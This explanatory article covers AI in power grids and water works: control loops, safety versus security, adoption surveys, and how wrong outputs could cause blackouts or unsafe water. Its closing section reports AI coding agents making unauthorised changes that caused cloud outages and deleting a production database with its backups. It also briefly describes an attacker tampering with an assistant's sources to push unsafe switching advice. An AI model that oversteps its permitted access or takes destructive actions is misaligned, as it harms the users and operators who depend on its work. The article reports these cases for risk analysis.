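# AI in power, water and other critical infrastructure: safety, security and why adoption is slow

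## What are cyber-physical systems, and where can AI be used in them?

Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as power and water supply, whose loss would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy. It depends on cyber-physical systems, in which computers sense and control physical equipment. A software error at a pumping station can therefore burst a pipe, and one at a substation can cut power to part of a city.

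Artificial intelligence (AI) is already used in these systems, mainly for forecasting and warning. In *Concept Note*, a proposal from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Sheh and Stanley (2026) expect infrastructure to rely increasingly on AI in both business computers and industrial control systems. How fast that happens, and how fast it should, depends greatly on what operators let the AI do, because predicting tomorrow's demand for water and opening a valve go wrong in different ways.

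### One reading in a water works

Suppose a town stores treated water in a tank on a hill, controlled in the ordinary way that NIST describes in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*. A sensor measures the water's depth as 3.1 metres and sends the figure to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer near the tank. An engineer has given the PLC a target, or set point, of 3.5 metres. The PLC compares the two numbers, uses its control algorithm to calculate how far to open the inlet valve, and sends the command to an actuator, the motor that turns the valve. As water flows in and the depth rises, the sensor sends a new figure and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop, because the output feeds back into the input. Such loops run continuously without needing anyone present, and each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

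Staff in a control centre monitor the tank remotely through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. A server there polls the PLC at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples), stores the readings in a database called a historian, and shows them on the operator's screen. If the depth leaves its permitted range, an alarm goes off. An operator who expects a hot evening and wants more water in the tank can type in a new set point of 3.8 metres instead of moving the valve directly. The server sends the set point to the PLC, which opens the valve.

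AI could be used at several points in this chain. A model could read the stored depths and predict the evening's demand. It could also suggest 3.8 metres to the operator, or write 3.8 into the PLC itself without anyone checking it first. The valve moves the same way whether a person or a model chose the number.

Engineers call the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes operational technology (OT), to distinguish it from office information technology (IT). OT increasingly uses the same standard computers and network protocols as IT, but their priorities are still very different. An IT department mainly protects the confidentiality and integrity of data, and can tolerate a slow network or a quick reboot. In OT, NIST puts human safety first and protection of the process second. A late command may be as harmful as a wrong one, and even a momentary stoppage may be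 unacceptable. Operators therefore plan outages days or weeks ahead and test everything exhaustively before putting it into service. The vendor and then the plant may have to test an update that an office would install overnight, and sometimes the plant must also revalidate the system.

OT components also have a longer life, which NIST puts at 10 to 15 years, sometimes more, compared with three to five for typical IT. Many plants still use operating systems that the vendor has stopped patching. Ordinary office precautions can be wrong for a plant, and NIST says no security measure is acceptable if it impairs safety. For example, locking a screen after a few mistyped passwords makes sense in an accounts department, but in a control room it could keep someone from stopping a pump.

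### Safety, security and the shutdown system

Safety and security are separate properties in this field. The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Its overview of the standard, IEC (2022), defines functional safety as the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. In other words, functional safety is freedom from unacceptable physical harm caused by a control system failing to act correctly. Security is the protection of systems and data against deliberate interference, theft or disruption.

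An example from IEC can show the difference between functional safety and security. A pressure vessel has a valve that must open within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, and this function must make a rupture 150 times rarer. Suppose the valve does this, but its controller accepts a new threshold from anyone on the plant network without a password. The vessel then has functional safety without security, because the controller responds correctly to the pressure only until somebody changes the threshold, for example from 2.6 to 26 bar.

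A system can also be secure but unsafe. A plant may lock its controller away and encrypt every message to it, but if an engineer wrote 6.2 instead of 2.6 in the specification, the vessel could burst without any intruder getting in.

Mistakes of that kind are common among the failures investigators have studied. IEC reproduces figures from a British Health and Safety Executive study of 34 control-system incidents. The primary cause of 44% was in the specification, and more than 60% came from faults present before the equipment entered service. The sample is small and comes from chemical and petroleum plant and machinery, so the percentages may not apply to water or power. The incidents still show that a control system can be dangerous without being attacked.

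Where a process could do serious harm, designers often add a safety shutdown system beside the ordinary controls. The best-known type, the safety instrumented system, has sensors, a logic unit, and valves or other devices that act on the process. Its only purpose is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a predetermined limit. Designers often keep it independent so that a failure of the normal controller cannot disable it, and in older plants they separated it physically and gave it no network connection. Some newer products let the two systems exchange data, though the safety system must still meet the same process-safety standard.

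According to NIST, these systems are typically used in chemical, refinery and nuclear processes. The tank on the hill would more likely have something simpler, such as a float switch that closes the inlet when the water is just below the rim, regardless of what the PLC does. If an AI model chose a bad set point, the switch would still stop the tank from overflowing, unless someone had also given the model a way to change the switch.

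### Kinds of AI, and where they run

The definition of AI is not fully settled. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from the US and six allied countries. It uses a definition from US law that is broad enough to include fixed control logic, and it classes some PLC routines and some shutdown systems as AI that does not learn. Under this definition, the tank may have used AI since it opened, and asking why adoption is slow would make little sense.

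The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, published in 2023, draws a more useful distinction, between automation and autonomy. Automation follows rules that people wrote in advance, as when a reactor protection system trips because a reading has passed a fixed limit. In an autonomous system, training an algorithm on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. The tank's PLC has always acted without a person too, but an engineer wrote the rule it follows. From here on, "AI" means software that gets its behaviour from data.

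That still leaves several kinds, which CISA distinguishes roughly as follows.

- Statistical forecasting fits a formula to past records, for instance one in which water demand rises with temperature and drops at weekends. It assumes fairly simple relationships, often linear ones.
- Machine learning finds the relationship from examples without anyone programming it, and it can cope with interactions that a simple formula would miss.
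- Large language models respond to written requests. Their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question may get a different answer the next time. One could summarise the tank's maintenance log.
- AI agents are programs that process data, make decisions and start actions, sometimes with a language model inside. An agent might read the same log and order a replacement part or, if someone had connected it to the controls, change the set point.

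CISA says statistical modelling and machine learning have been used in infrastructure engineering for "many years". Electric utilities have long forecast demand, and machine-learning models now often beat classical statistical ones at it, according to *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University likewise describes prediction and anomaly detection as familiar tools in cyber defence and other business activities. CSET sees the recent change as generative AI, which produces text or code, and the agents built on it. "Many years" is vague, and this evidence supports it much better for forecasting and detection than for control.

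The Purdue model divides an industrial network into levels, from field devices at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. Engineers can use these levels to describe where in a plant an AI model runs. The table below is based on CISA's list of AI uses, with waterworks added.

| Purdue level | In the water works | An AI use at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Depth sensor, valve motor | Readings from the devices serve as training data for models |
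| 1: local controllers | PLC | A small pre-trained model in the controller flags abnormal readings |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA server, operator's screen | A model looks for early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historian | A model predicts from stored data when a pump will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Planning and office systems | A language model or agent helps to streamline business processes |

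Predictive models typically belong to levels 0 to 3 and language models to levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. CISA's list includes both established and potential uses, so it shows where AI could be used but can't be used to count what plants have installed. Nearly all the listed uses involve detecting, predicting or advising. The closest to control is at level 1, where some controllers run models that help balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state.

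A model's Purdue level tells you where it runs, but not what its output can affect. A model inside the PLC may only flag odd readings, while a model on an office server could empty the tank if its output can reach the set point.

### From forecasting to autonomous control

A separate scale is therefore needed for how directly an AI's output acts on equipment. The tank can illustrate each of the scale's four steps.

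- Forecasting: the model predicts this evening's demand, and the operator works out what to do about it.
- Decision support: the model warns that the tank will run low, or recommends a set point of 3.8 metres, and the operator decides whether to use it.
- Supervised active control: the model changes the set point itself while a person watches and can intervene.
- Autonomous active control: the model changes the set point and nobody supervises it.

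Forecasting is strictly a form of decision support, since a person still decides what to do. It is a separate step on the scale because utilities have so much experience with it and because a forecast does not recommend an action. The biggest difference on the scale is between decision support and active control. CISA similarly distinguishes "passive" from "active" systems, because when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

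The NRC has an official counterpart with five levels, which it calls notional. Level 0 is no AI. Level 1 covers AI that would not affect a plant's safety, security or control, while level 2 covers recommendations that could, and that a person vets and carries out. Level 3, machine decisions under human supervision, corresponds to supervised active control, and level 4 is full autonomy. A recommendation about office scheduling and one about reactor power are both decision support, but they fall on different NRC levels, because advice can differ in risk even when a person reviews it. The agency expects that higher levels may need closer regulatory scrutiny.

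In power grids, load forecasting is at the bottom of the scale. Stewart and colleagues describe a decision-support pilot at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid. Its operators traditionally sift by hand through outage reports, many in free text, to judge the effect on the grid. The pilot software extracts the relevant terms, matches outages with weather and SCADA data, and presents the result in plain language. It is designed to leave decisions about outages to people. Stewart and colleagues also find that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation, which is at the top of the scale.

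How much an AI does on its own is also separate from how directly it affects equipment. Stewart and colleagues would let AI text customers about an outage without human approval, but would keep a person supervising any AI that controls a transmission breaker. The texting system is fully automatic, but it isn't active control because it changes nothing on the grid.

Some products cover several steps. Entergy Louisiana, an electric utility, uses AI to forecast from smart-meter data which transformers are close to failure, so that crews can replace them early. Stewart and colleagues present the system as a success for closed-loop optimisation because it can also reconfigure the network. They relay a report that it prevented 536 outages by automatically rerouting power and isolating faults. That total does not separate the benefit of a learned model operating switches from the benefit of crews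 knowing which transformers to visit. Classifying the whole system as AI control would therefore count a good deal of forecasting as control.

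## Does AI adoption in power and water really lag?

Official figures show that utilities in the European Union (EU) are more likely to use AI than companies overall. In 2025, 34% of electricity and utilities companies used AI, compared with 20% of all companies, according to *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, an article on the EU's open-data portal, data.europa.eu, that uses data from the statistics office Eurostat. The share was over 60% among information and communication firms and 40% among professional and scientific firms. It was generally below 12% in construction, transport, and accommodation and food.

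The lead is recent. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* reported that 9% of electricity, gas and water supply companies used AI in 2021, compared with 7.7% of all companies. If the two sector labels cover the same companies, which seems likely, utilities went from slightly above average to 14 percentage points above it in four years.

These figures count companies that use AI for any purpose, so they can include a utility that uses no AI in operating its pumps or breakers. This makes them weaker evidence against the idea that power and water adopt AI slowly.

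### What counts as "use"

Eurostat counts a company as an AI user if it has at least one AI technology, so a water company that uses a language model to sort complaint letters counts the same as one that uses a model to run its pumps. Across all sectors, the common technologies are office tools. About 12% of companies use AI to analyse text, 10% to create images, video or audio, and 9% to generate text, speech or code. The survey also excludes firms with fewer than ten employees or self-employed persons, according to Eurostat's notes on the 2024 round, reprinted by EU Reporter.

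The US Census Bureau instead asks firms of every size that have employees whether they used AI in any business function during the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". The change made a big difference. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, reports that 10% of firms used AI in September 2025 under the old wording and 17.3% in November under the new one. For a utility, the old question was arguably better because it covered AI used to produce electricity and water, and would not have counted writing a press release with a chatbot.

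The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the national AI adoption rate at 19.8% in early May 2026. TechInformed, reporting on a government working paper that uses the same survey, gives just over 21% for the second quarter. *Fortune*, in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), reports a Census figure of one in four.

The Census article gives no adoption rate for utilities, so the table below lacks the figure that would be most useful for comparison. Some of the table's US figures come from *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

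| Sector | EU, 2025 | US, late 2025 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | over 60% | 39.7% |
| Professional and scientific services | 40% | nearly 40% |
| Electricity and other utilities | 34% | not given |
| Finance and insurance | not given | 33.9% |
| All companies | 20.0% | 19.8% |
| Manufacturing | not given | about 12% |
| Construction and transport | generally below 12% | below 10% |

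The two columns aren't really comparable, because they are based on different questions and different sizes of firm. In the US column, industries that do physical work tend to be below average. American utilities lag if they resemble American manufacturers, but not if they resemble European utilities.

Firm size probably explains part of the European lead. In the US, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in spring 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a special Census supplement on AI and also found higher use among large firms. Its abstract reports that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Companies that run power networks are rarely tiny, so comparing utilities with all companies somewhat overstates their lead.

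Among firms in the supplement that had adopted AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development and 41% in IT. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the functions least likely to use it. So even outside critical infrastructure, firms mostly don't use AI to run the process that makes their product. About 117,000 businesses answered, but that was only about 10% of those asked. If AI users were more willing to reply, the adoption rates are too high.

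Another way to measure adoption is to ask workers how much time AI saves them. Poleg's *Where Generative AI Saves Time, by Industry* charts US survey data up to mid-2026. Utility workers report that generative AI saves them around 1% of their hours, similar to workers in public administration, mining and hospitality, while those in information, finance and professional services report 3% to 4%. The exact figures are not very reliable, because the samples for single industries are small and people are estimating their own savings. The ordering is more believable, and it fits Poleg's explanation that the tools help most where work already consists of words and numbers. Utilities do lag on this measure, but for a reason that has little to do with caution about safety.

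The official figures show almost nothing about AI adoption in water. Eurostat's 2021 category combines water supply with electricity and gas. If the category had equal numbers of power and water companies, 34% overall could mean 45% in power and 23% in water, or the reverse. The Census survey covers businesses, so it would probably miss a waterworks run by a city department.

### The 2024 survey of the North American grid

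A survey about particular tasks avoids most of these problems. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's large power grids, published one in November 2024. In it, 47 respondents from the grid industry rated each possible use of AI from 0 (will not use) to 5 (in production).

Load forecasting (predicting electricity demand) averaged 2.83, predicting equipment failures 1.76, and generating switching orders 1.08. A switching order lists the breakers and switches to open or close in sequence, for instance to isolate a line before a crew repairs it. Thirty percent of respondents reported bans on public AI tools.

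The order is consistent with people being less willing to use AI where a mistake would affect the equipment more directly. Respondents were reluctant about the lowest-scoring of these tasks even though it isn't necessarily active control. Software can provide decision support by drafting a switching order for a person to check and carry out.

The averages for these 47 respondents can conceal very different situations. AI load forecasting would score 2.83 if 26 respondents had it in production, 20 had ruled it out and one was at 3, but also if 39 were at 3, eight were at 2 and nobody had it in production. The low score for switching orders is more informative, because an average of 1.08 means that no more than about ten of the 47 could have had such a tool in production.

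Some of these results could also be due to chance. If the 47 were a random sample, the 30% reporting bans would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The 1.75-point gap between load forecasting and switching orders is too large to be due to chance, even if the answers were as scattered as the scale allows. The 0.68-point gap between equipment failures and switching orders might be due to chance.

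These calculations don't help if the sample was unrepresentative. People interested in AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it, which would raise every average but probably affect the order of the tasks less. The survey is therefore good evidence that forecasting was ahead of switching in 2024, but weak evidence of how many utilities used either. Because it is two years old, it is also of little use for estimating current levels.

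### What utilities and grid operators use now

The later evidence consists mostly of reports about single organisations and tools. These can show that something exists, but not how common it is.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load, with some 1,250 generating units. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two current uses of machine learning, neither of which operates equipment. One forecasts how much charge batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The other detects anomalies in market prices, such as sudden spikes.

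Beyond these two tools, ERCOT describes only potential uses of AI for itself, although it calls adapting to the grid with AI a strategic priority. It sees promise in AI recommendations for operators during grid stress, and eventually in better real-time control. It is more guarded about large language models because it considers their probabilistic output a limit on their reliability in critical applications.

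The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the electricity industry, is building assistants around those same language models. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), a set of slides from March, presents several:

- aLLarMa answers plain-English questions about grid alarms, such as which ones keep switching on and off. It keeps operational data separate from the language model, and EPRI claims that its guardrails eliminate hallucinations, which would be a remarkable result for any such system. Anyone can test a demonstration version. An update in 2026 added "basic suggested actions", so the tool has started to recommend as well as explain.
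- Raphson helps engineers with planning studies. An engineer states an objective, the software proposes a scope of work for approval, and a group of AI agents then runs the simulations and writes a report.
- A further assistant, still a prototype, helps to write scripts that simulate very fast electrical disturbances.

EPRI is also experimenting with Raphson on protective relays, the devices that detect a fault and signal a breaker to open. The agent is meant to check relay coordination and update relay settings. This is still planning work, and an engineer reviews the results. But if the engineer then loads those settings into real relays, the AI's output will influence when part of the grid disconnects, possibly months after anyone last looked at that output.

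*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, October 2026) is consistent with this. It describes utilities using AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance. Uneven outputs, and outputs that nobody can audit, are holding back broader use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why. Forecasting and maintenance were also the top two of the three tasks in NERC's survey, so the order seems to have lasted even though the technology has changed a great deal since 2024.

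The table below shows where these examples fall on the scale from forecasting to autonomous control. It also includes the two examples that Stewart and colleagues described at the California grid operator and Entergy Louisiana.

| Where | What the AI does | Step on the scale | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | Predicts battery charge and large customers' demand | Forecasting | In use by August 2025 |
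| ERCOT | Flags odd market prices | Decision support | In use by August 2025 |
| California grid operator | Sorts and explains outage reports | Decision support | Pilot |
| EPRI | Explains alarms, suggests basic actions | Decision support | Public demonstration |
| EPRI | Runs planning studies, checks relay settings | Decision support | Relay work experimental |
| Entergy Louisiana | Predicts transformer failures; the system also reroutes power | Forecasting and active control | In use |

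Entergy Louisiana is the only entry in the table with active control, and a learned model may not do all the rerouting there. The table includes no water utilities.

### AI that staff use without approval

An inventory of approved systems misses the tools that employees choose for themselves. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, call this "shadow AI". Their study of it in critical infrastructure, *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), is based on interviews with 32 senior staff at 27 Australian operators in communications, energy, and water and sewerage, held between December 2025 and April 2026.

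People at 26 of the 27 organisations said that staff were using AI tools without approval. Some estimated that 80% or 90% of employees did so. The users included operational staff, managers, developers and even administrators with elevated access to computer systems. One interviewee admitted preparing a technical report with an unapproved tool. This unapproved use, known as shadow AI, had usually begun before the organisation provided official tools, and it continued afterwards. The remaining organisation had blocked unapproved tools early and comprehensively. It reported observing no such use, but staff could still have used AI on their own phones.

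The researchers recruited through professional networks and did not try to get a statistically representative sample. The managers they interviewed were guessing about other people's behaviour, so "80% or 90%" is an impression. Managers may also know little about what happens on a night shift at a treatment plant, a limitation the researchers partly acknowledge. Still, 26 out of 27 is so lopsided that the basic finding would hold even with a good deal of error.

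Staff typically typed into a public chatbot and read the reply. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found no evidence of unapproved agents or of unapproved AI in safety-critical functions, and no major incidents. But the interviews suggest that language models already affect reports and other documents at utilities that are very cautious about officially adopting them. An engineer who relies on a chatbot's summary of a maintenance manual is using AI for decision support, whether or not the company has a policy on it.

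Official surveys may catch some of this. The Census supplement asks separately whether employees used AI for work tasks, and NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* gives the national figures: 22.6% of firms reported use by employees and 17.9% reported use by the business. But respondents can report only the use they know about, and people tend not to tell management when they use a banned tool. For the same reason, the bans in NERC's survey are poor evidence that employees aren't using AI.

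### Is AI entering the control loop?

Robert Lee, chief executive of the industrial security firm Dragos, thinks the danger is that AI is being adopted too fast. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), Lee says industrial plants for years used machine learning mostly for modelling, weather forecasting and similar support, which carried some risk but left critical decisions to people. He says early adopters are now putting AI controllers and software directly into operations, and reports "some early deployments" of AI agents, or serious talks about them, at battery, solar and wind farms and in mining.

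On this account, chief executives, boards and investors are pushing for AI because they want lower costs and fear falling behind competitors. Lee thinks that companies would not buy the same products so quickly if they weren't labeled "AI", and that the hurry leaves less time for testing.

Lee particularly worries that an AI vendor could go bankrupt or change hands and its product suddenly disappear, leaving a plant's staff who no longer know how to run it without the product. Lee also worries that AI could make a plant so complicated that engineers can't work out why something failed. Many operators already don't monitor their industrial networks properly, and adding AI would make those systems more complex.

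Dragos sells software for monitoring industrial networks. Lee's article recommends such monitoring and names the company's own product, so Dragos has an obvious commercial interest in persuading readers. But some of the advice doesn't promote the product and would be sensible from anyone, such as keeping the ability to operate by hand and asking vendors what happens to the service if they fail. Lee also presumably sees inside more plants than most academics or officials do.

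The bigger weakness is that the article names no site or operator and gives no count, so "some early deployments" could mean three battery farms or three hundred. Its claim that adoption will outpace risk management is also partly a forecast that depends on companies failing to act. The article supports the view that AI-driven control has begun in some newer kinds of power plant, but it doesn't show that the practice is common or has reached the substations and water works that most people depend on.

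Lee's argument is also compatible with a lag, because adoption can be slow compared with office software and still too fast for the engineering checks to keep up. If one battery farm in fifty had an AI controller, AI would be used far less for control than for forecasting, but that one farm could still have installed its controller before anyone had tested it properly.

At least in electricity, AI adoption does not lag in forecasting and probably does not lag in maintenance planning. Official adoption of generative AI is cautious and the reported time savings are small, but employees use it more widely than managers have approved. On the available evidence, the use of AI for active control lags well behind these uses, and autonomous control of major grid equipment seems rare. That evidence comes mostly from North America, Europe and Australia, and operators elsewhere may have gone further.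 Nobody appears to have published figures good enough to show whether water is ahead of or behind power.

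## How can a wrong AI output cause physical damage or a blackout?

If a wrong AI output reaches a generator, a breaker or a chemical pump, the physical effects may start before anyone notices. Correcting the output or restoring a backup won't repair a cracked turbine blade or recall water that people have already drunk.

Power grids can fail across whole countries within seconds, because supply must match demand continuously and a failure in one part shifts load onto others. Water systems allow more time to correct errors because tanks store water, but those errors can make people ill.

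### A forecast that is 4% too low

Batteries store some electricity, but power stations must generate most of it at the moment customers use it. When they generate too little, the generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal 60 cycles per second (50 in Europe). Stewart and colleagues give 59.8 to 60.2 as a typical range in the US, and say AI software must recognise a drop of only 0.2 as a major event.

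Larger deviations in grid frequency cause vibrations that can damage turbine blades, according to the *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the official investigation by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. If the frequency drops very low, automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers (load shedding) to save the rest of the system.

Suppose a grid operator uses an AI forecast to decide which power stations will run this evening. The forecast is 48 GW, so the operator schedules that much supply, but demand turns out to be 50 GW. The forecast was 4% too low, which leaves supply 2 GW short. Reserve plants provide 1.5 GW, and the operator has to cut off customers who are using the remaining 0.5 GW. If the average home uses 1 kilowatt, half a million homes lose power.

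If the forecast had been only 3% too low, the reserve would have covered the gap and nobody would have noticed. A model's average accuracy can therefore be a misleading guide to the risk of a power cut. A model that is 2.5% low every evening never uses up the reserve. A model that is 1% low on 99 evenings and 4% low on the hundredth has a smaller average error, about 1%, but causes a power cut on the hundredth evening.

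Real operators have other options, such as updating the forecast during the day or importing power from neighbours. Imports help less if the neighbours use the same model and its forecast is too low for them as well. In *SoK*, a review of AI security in infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn that shared models and synchronised automation can spread failures along routes that a map of the physical connections would not show.

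### How the 2003 blackout spread

Load shedding is controlled, so a bad forecast doesn't necessarily cause a wider collapse. In a cascading failure, equipment that disconnects overloads other equipment, which then disconnects too.

Electricity flows along every available path, and operators can't close a valve to keep it off a particular line. When one line disconnects, its power shifts at once to the others, which heat up, expand and sag closer to the ground. Operators therefore run the grid so that it can lose any single major line or generator without overloading the rest, a rule called the N-1 criterion. After such a loss, they have at most 30 minutes to make the grid ready for the next one.

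On 14 August 2003 FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, failed to do this because its operators didn't know they had lost anything.

- **14:14.** The control room's alarm software stalled while processing an alarm. Data kept arriving, but nothing alerted the operators to changes, and the software had no alarm for its own failure.
- **14:41.** The main server failed. Its programs, including the stalled one, moved to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later.
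- **15:05.** A major transmission line touched an overgrown tree and disconnected, although it was carrying only 44% of its rated load.
- **15:32.** A second line, now carrying extra power and at 88% of its rating, sagged further and hit another tree.
- **15:41.** A third line hit a tree at 93% of its emergency rating. Smaller lines were now overloaded, and they failed one after another.
- **16:05:57.** A fourth major line, heavily overloaded, disconnected. From then on the cascade was unstoppable.
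- **16:13.** More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants were down.

In the last few minutes, the grid's protective relays disconnected many lines that had no fault, which pushed still more power onto the remaining lines. Relays detect a short circuit by its high current and low voltage, but an overloaded grid can produce the same readings.

The blackout affected about 50 million people and cost the US between $4 billion and $10 billion. The investigators calculated that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have prevented the blackout, which cut off 61,800 MW, about 41 times as much.

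The alarm software was part of a conventional control system that FirstEnergy had used since 1995, so AI did not cause this blackout. When a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report, which didn't match what the company's own system showed. An AI model that classified real faults as normal would leave operators equally uninformed.

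Low demand forecasts did not cause the 2003 Northeast blackout, although several large grid operators in the region had forecast demand too low for four days in a row. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that just before the first major line failed, the grid could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. Forecasts are often wrong, and a well-run grid can usually keep operating despite the error.

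NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and attributes the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. That seems right, since FirstEnergy had let the trees grow and its IT staff restarted the server without asking the control room whether the alarms were working. A wrong AI output would probably also need other weaknesses to cause a blackout, but these can go unnoticed for years.

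### Spain and Portugal, 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 was much faster, and it came from excessive voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the official findings by the association of European grid operators, reports that generators producing 355 MW in the Spanish province of Granada disconnected at 12:32:57, followed by another 727 MW 19 seconds later and 928 MW a second after that. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the Granada disconnection, Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication.

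The cascade involved reactive power, the part of alternating current that sustains electric and magnetic fields in equipment. Too much of it in one area pushes the voltage up. Some Spanish generators had been absorbing it. When they disconnected, the voltage rose, which caused more generators to disconnect and pushed the voltage higher still. Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers, started but couldn't stop the blackout. It helps when there is too little power, but it doesn't lower excessive voltage and can even raise it by leaving lines lightly loaded.

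The panel found no single root cause and does not list AI among the factors. One factor was that staff had to switch on shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand. A minute before the collapse, about 58% of their capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

People were too slow to respond, but the evidence supports faster automation more than it supports giving AI active control, because ENTSO-E says existing technology can solve the problems it identified. The speed also makes AI control riskier, because nobody could correct a wrong adjustment within 24 seconds.

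### A wrong dose at the water works

A dosing error would develop more slowly. Suppose the treatment works that supplies the tank on the hill treats 400,000 litres of water an hour. It adds chlorine to kill microbes, but organic matter in the water also uses up chlorine. In this example, organic matter normally uses up 1 milligram per litre, so the works adds 2, leaving 1 to protect the water on its way to people's taps.

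An AI model sets the chlorine dose from readings of the river water. Its training data comes from three dry years. Then a storm washes soil and leaves into the river, and the organic matter uses up 3 milligrams of chlorine per litre. The training data has no examples of such water, and the model raises the dose only to 2.5 milligrams per litre. No chlorine is left over, and some bacteria survive. In five hours, 2 million litres of poorly disinfected water flow into the tank.

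A chlorine meter at the outlet should reveal this within minutes. But if the meter is stuck on an old reading, this second fault hides the first, as in Ohio. Laboratory tests for bacteria typically take about a day, and by then people have drunk the water. Correcting the dose helps only the water treated from then on, so the utility still has to flush the pipes and tell the town to boil its water.

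### How models go wrong without an attacker

Someone could produce many of the same errors deliberately, by feeding a model false readings for example, but they also happen by accident.

The storm caused an extrapolation failure, an error a model makes in conditions unlike its training data. This could happen in a grid. The Iberian blackout was the first of its kind in Europe, so a model trained on earlier European blackouts would have had no example of it and might have recommended more load shedding. Developers can add simulated emergencies to the training data, but Stewart and colleagues warn that inaccuracies in simulations can add up to around 10%, and that simulations often leave out unusual cases the researcher didn't think of.

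Biased data can be harder to spot, because the records may be accurate. Stewart and colleagues describe how, if dispatchers keep putting off rural repairs after storms, a model that retrains on those decisions can learn to give rural areas low priority, so people there spend longer without heating or light. Records can also be misread. A zero in a control system may mean that a sensor is offline, and a model that treats it as a real reading could report a live line as dead.

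An AI model can cause damage by doing exactly what its designers asked if they chose the wrong objective. California's Pacific Gas and Electric sometimes cuts off power in dry, windy weather because a damaged line could start a wildfire. A model whose only objective was to minimise the hours customers spend without power would keep those lines on. Its designers could add a penalty for fires, but they would have to decide how many hours without power are as bad as a given risk of fire. Stewart and colleagues think safety should come first, because a temporary outage is better than deaths or a wildfire. That rule is sensible for fires, but it is harder to apply when some of the people who lose power depend on medical equipment at home.

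Model drift, the loss of accuracy over time, can turn a good forecast into the bad one in the first example. Suppose a forecast is 1% too low when a utility installs it. Over the next few years, many homes get heat pumps and a data centre opens, whose demand depends more on its computing jobs than on the weather or the time of day. The forecast is now 4% too low on cold evenings. Because the error grows gradually and the reserve covers the shortfall, the problem can go unnoticed until demand is high enough to expose it.

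Large language models can also invent answers. If an engineer asks one for a switching order and it leaves out a switch, the repair crew could touch a live conductor unless someone catches the error. Thapa and colleagues describe a similar scenario in which an attacker has tampered with an assistant's sources, and a hurried operator accepts its unsafe switching advice because it looks like normal procedure. An invented answer could lead the operator to make the same mistake.

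Even a correct answer can do harm if it arrives too late. Stewart and colleagues give the example of a battery that must respond within one second but whose data take five seconds to arrive. If a shortage has become a surplus by then, a command to release more power will make the imbalance worse.

### Has AI caused an outage yet?

A search of public incident records found no power cut or water failure caused by an AI system's mistake, though the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, added 148 entries between May and July 2026, bringing its numbering to 1,618 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). Attackers have used AI against utilities, including in the break-in at a Mexican water company described in WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), but those cases involve deliberate harm.

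The nearest accidental cases come from computing. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. One entry, OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), describes at least two outages at Amazon's cloud business after a coding tool made unauthorised changes. One lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a case in which customers of a rental-management company lost service for 30 hours, along with reservations and other records. These cases show that AI agents with enough access can cause serious outages by mistake, but not how often a utility's controls would let such a mistake through.

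AI has also caused physical damage through its power use rather than through a wrong output. Sudden swings in the power that AI computing draws have worn out batteries, generators and cooling units in data centres, according to the OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026).

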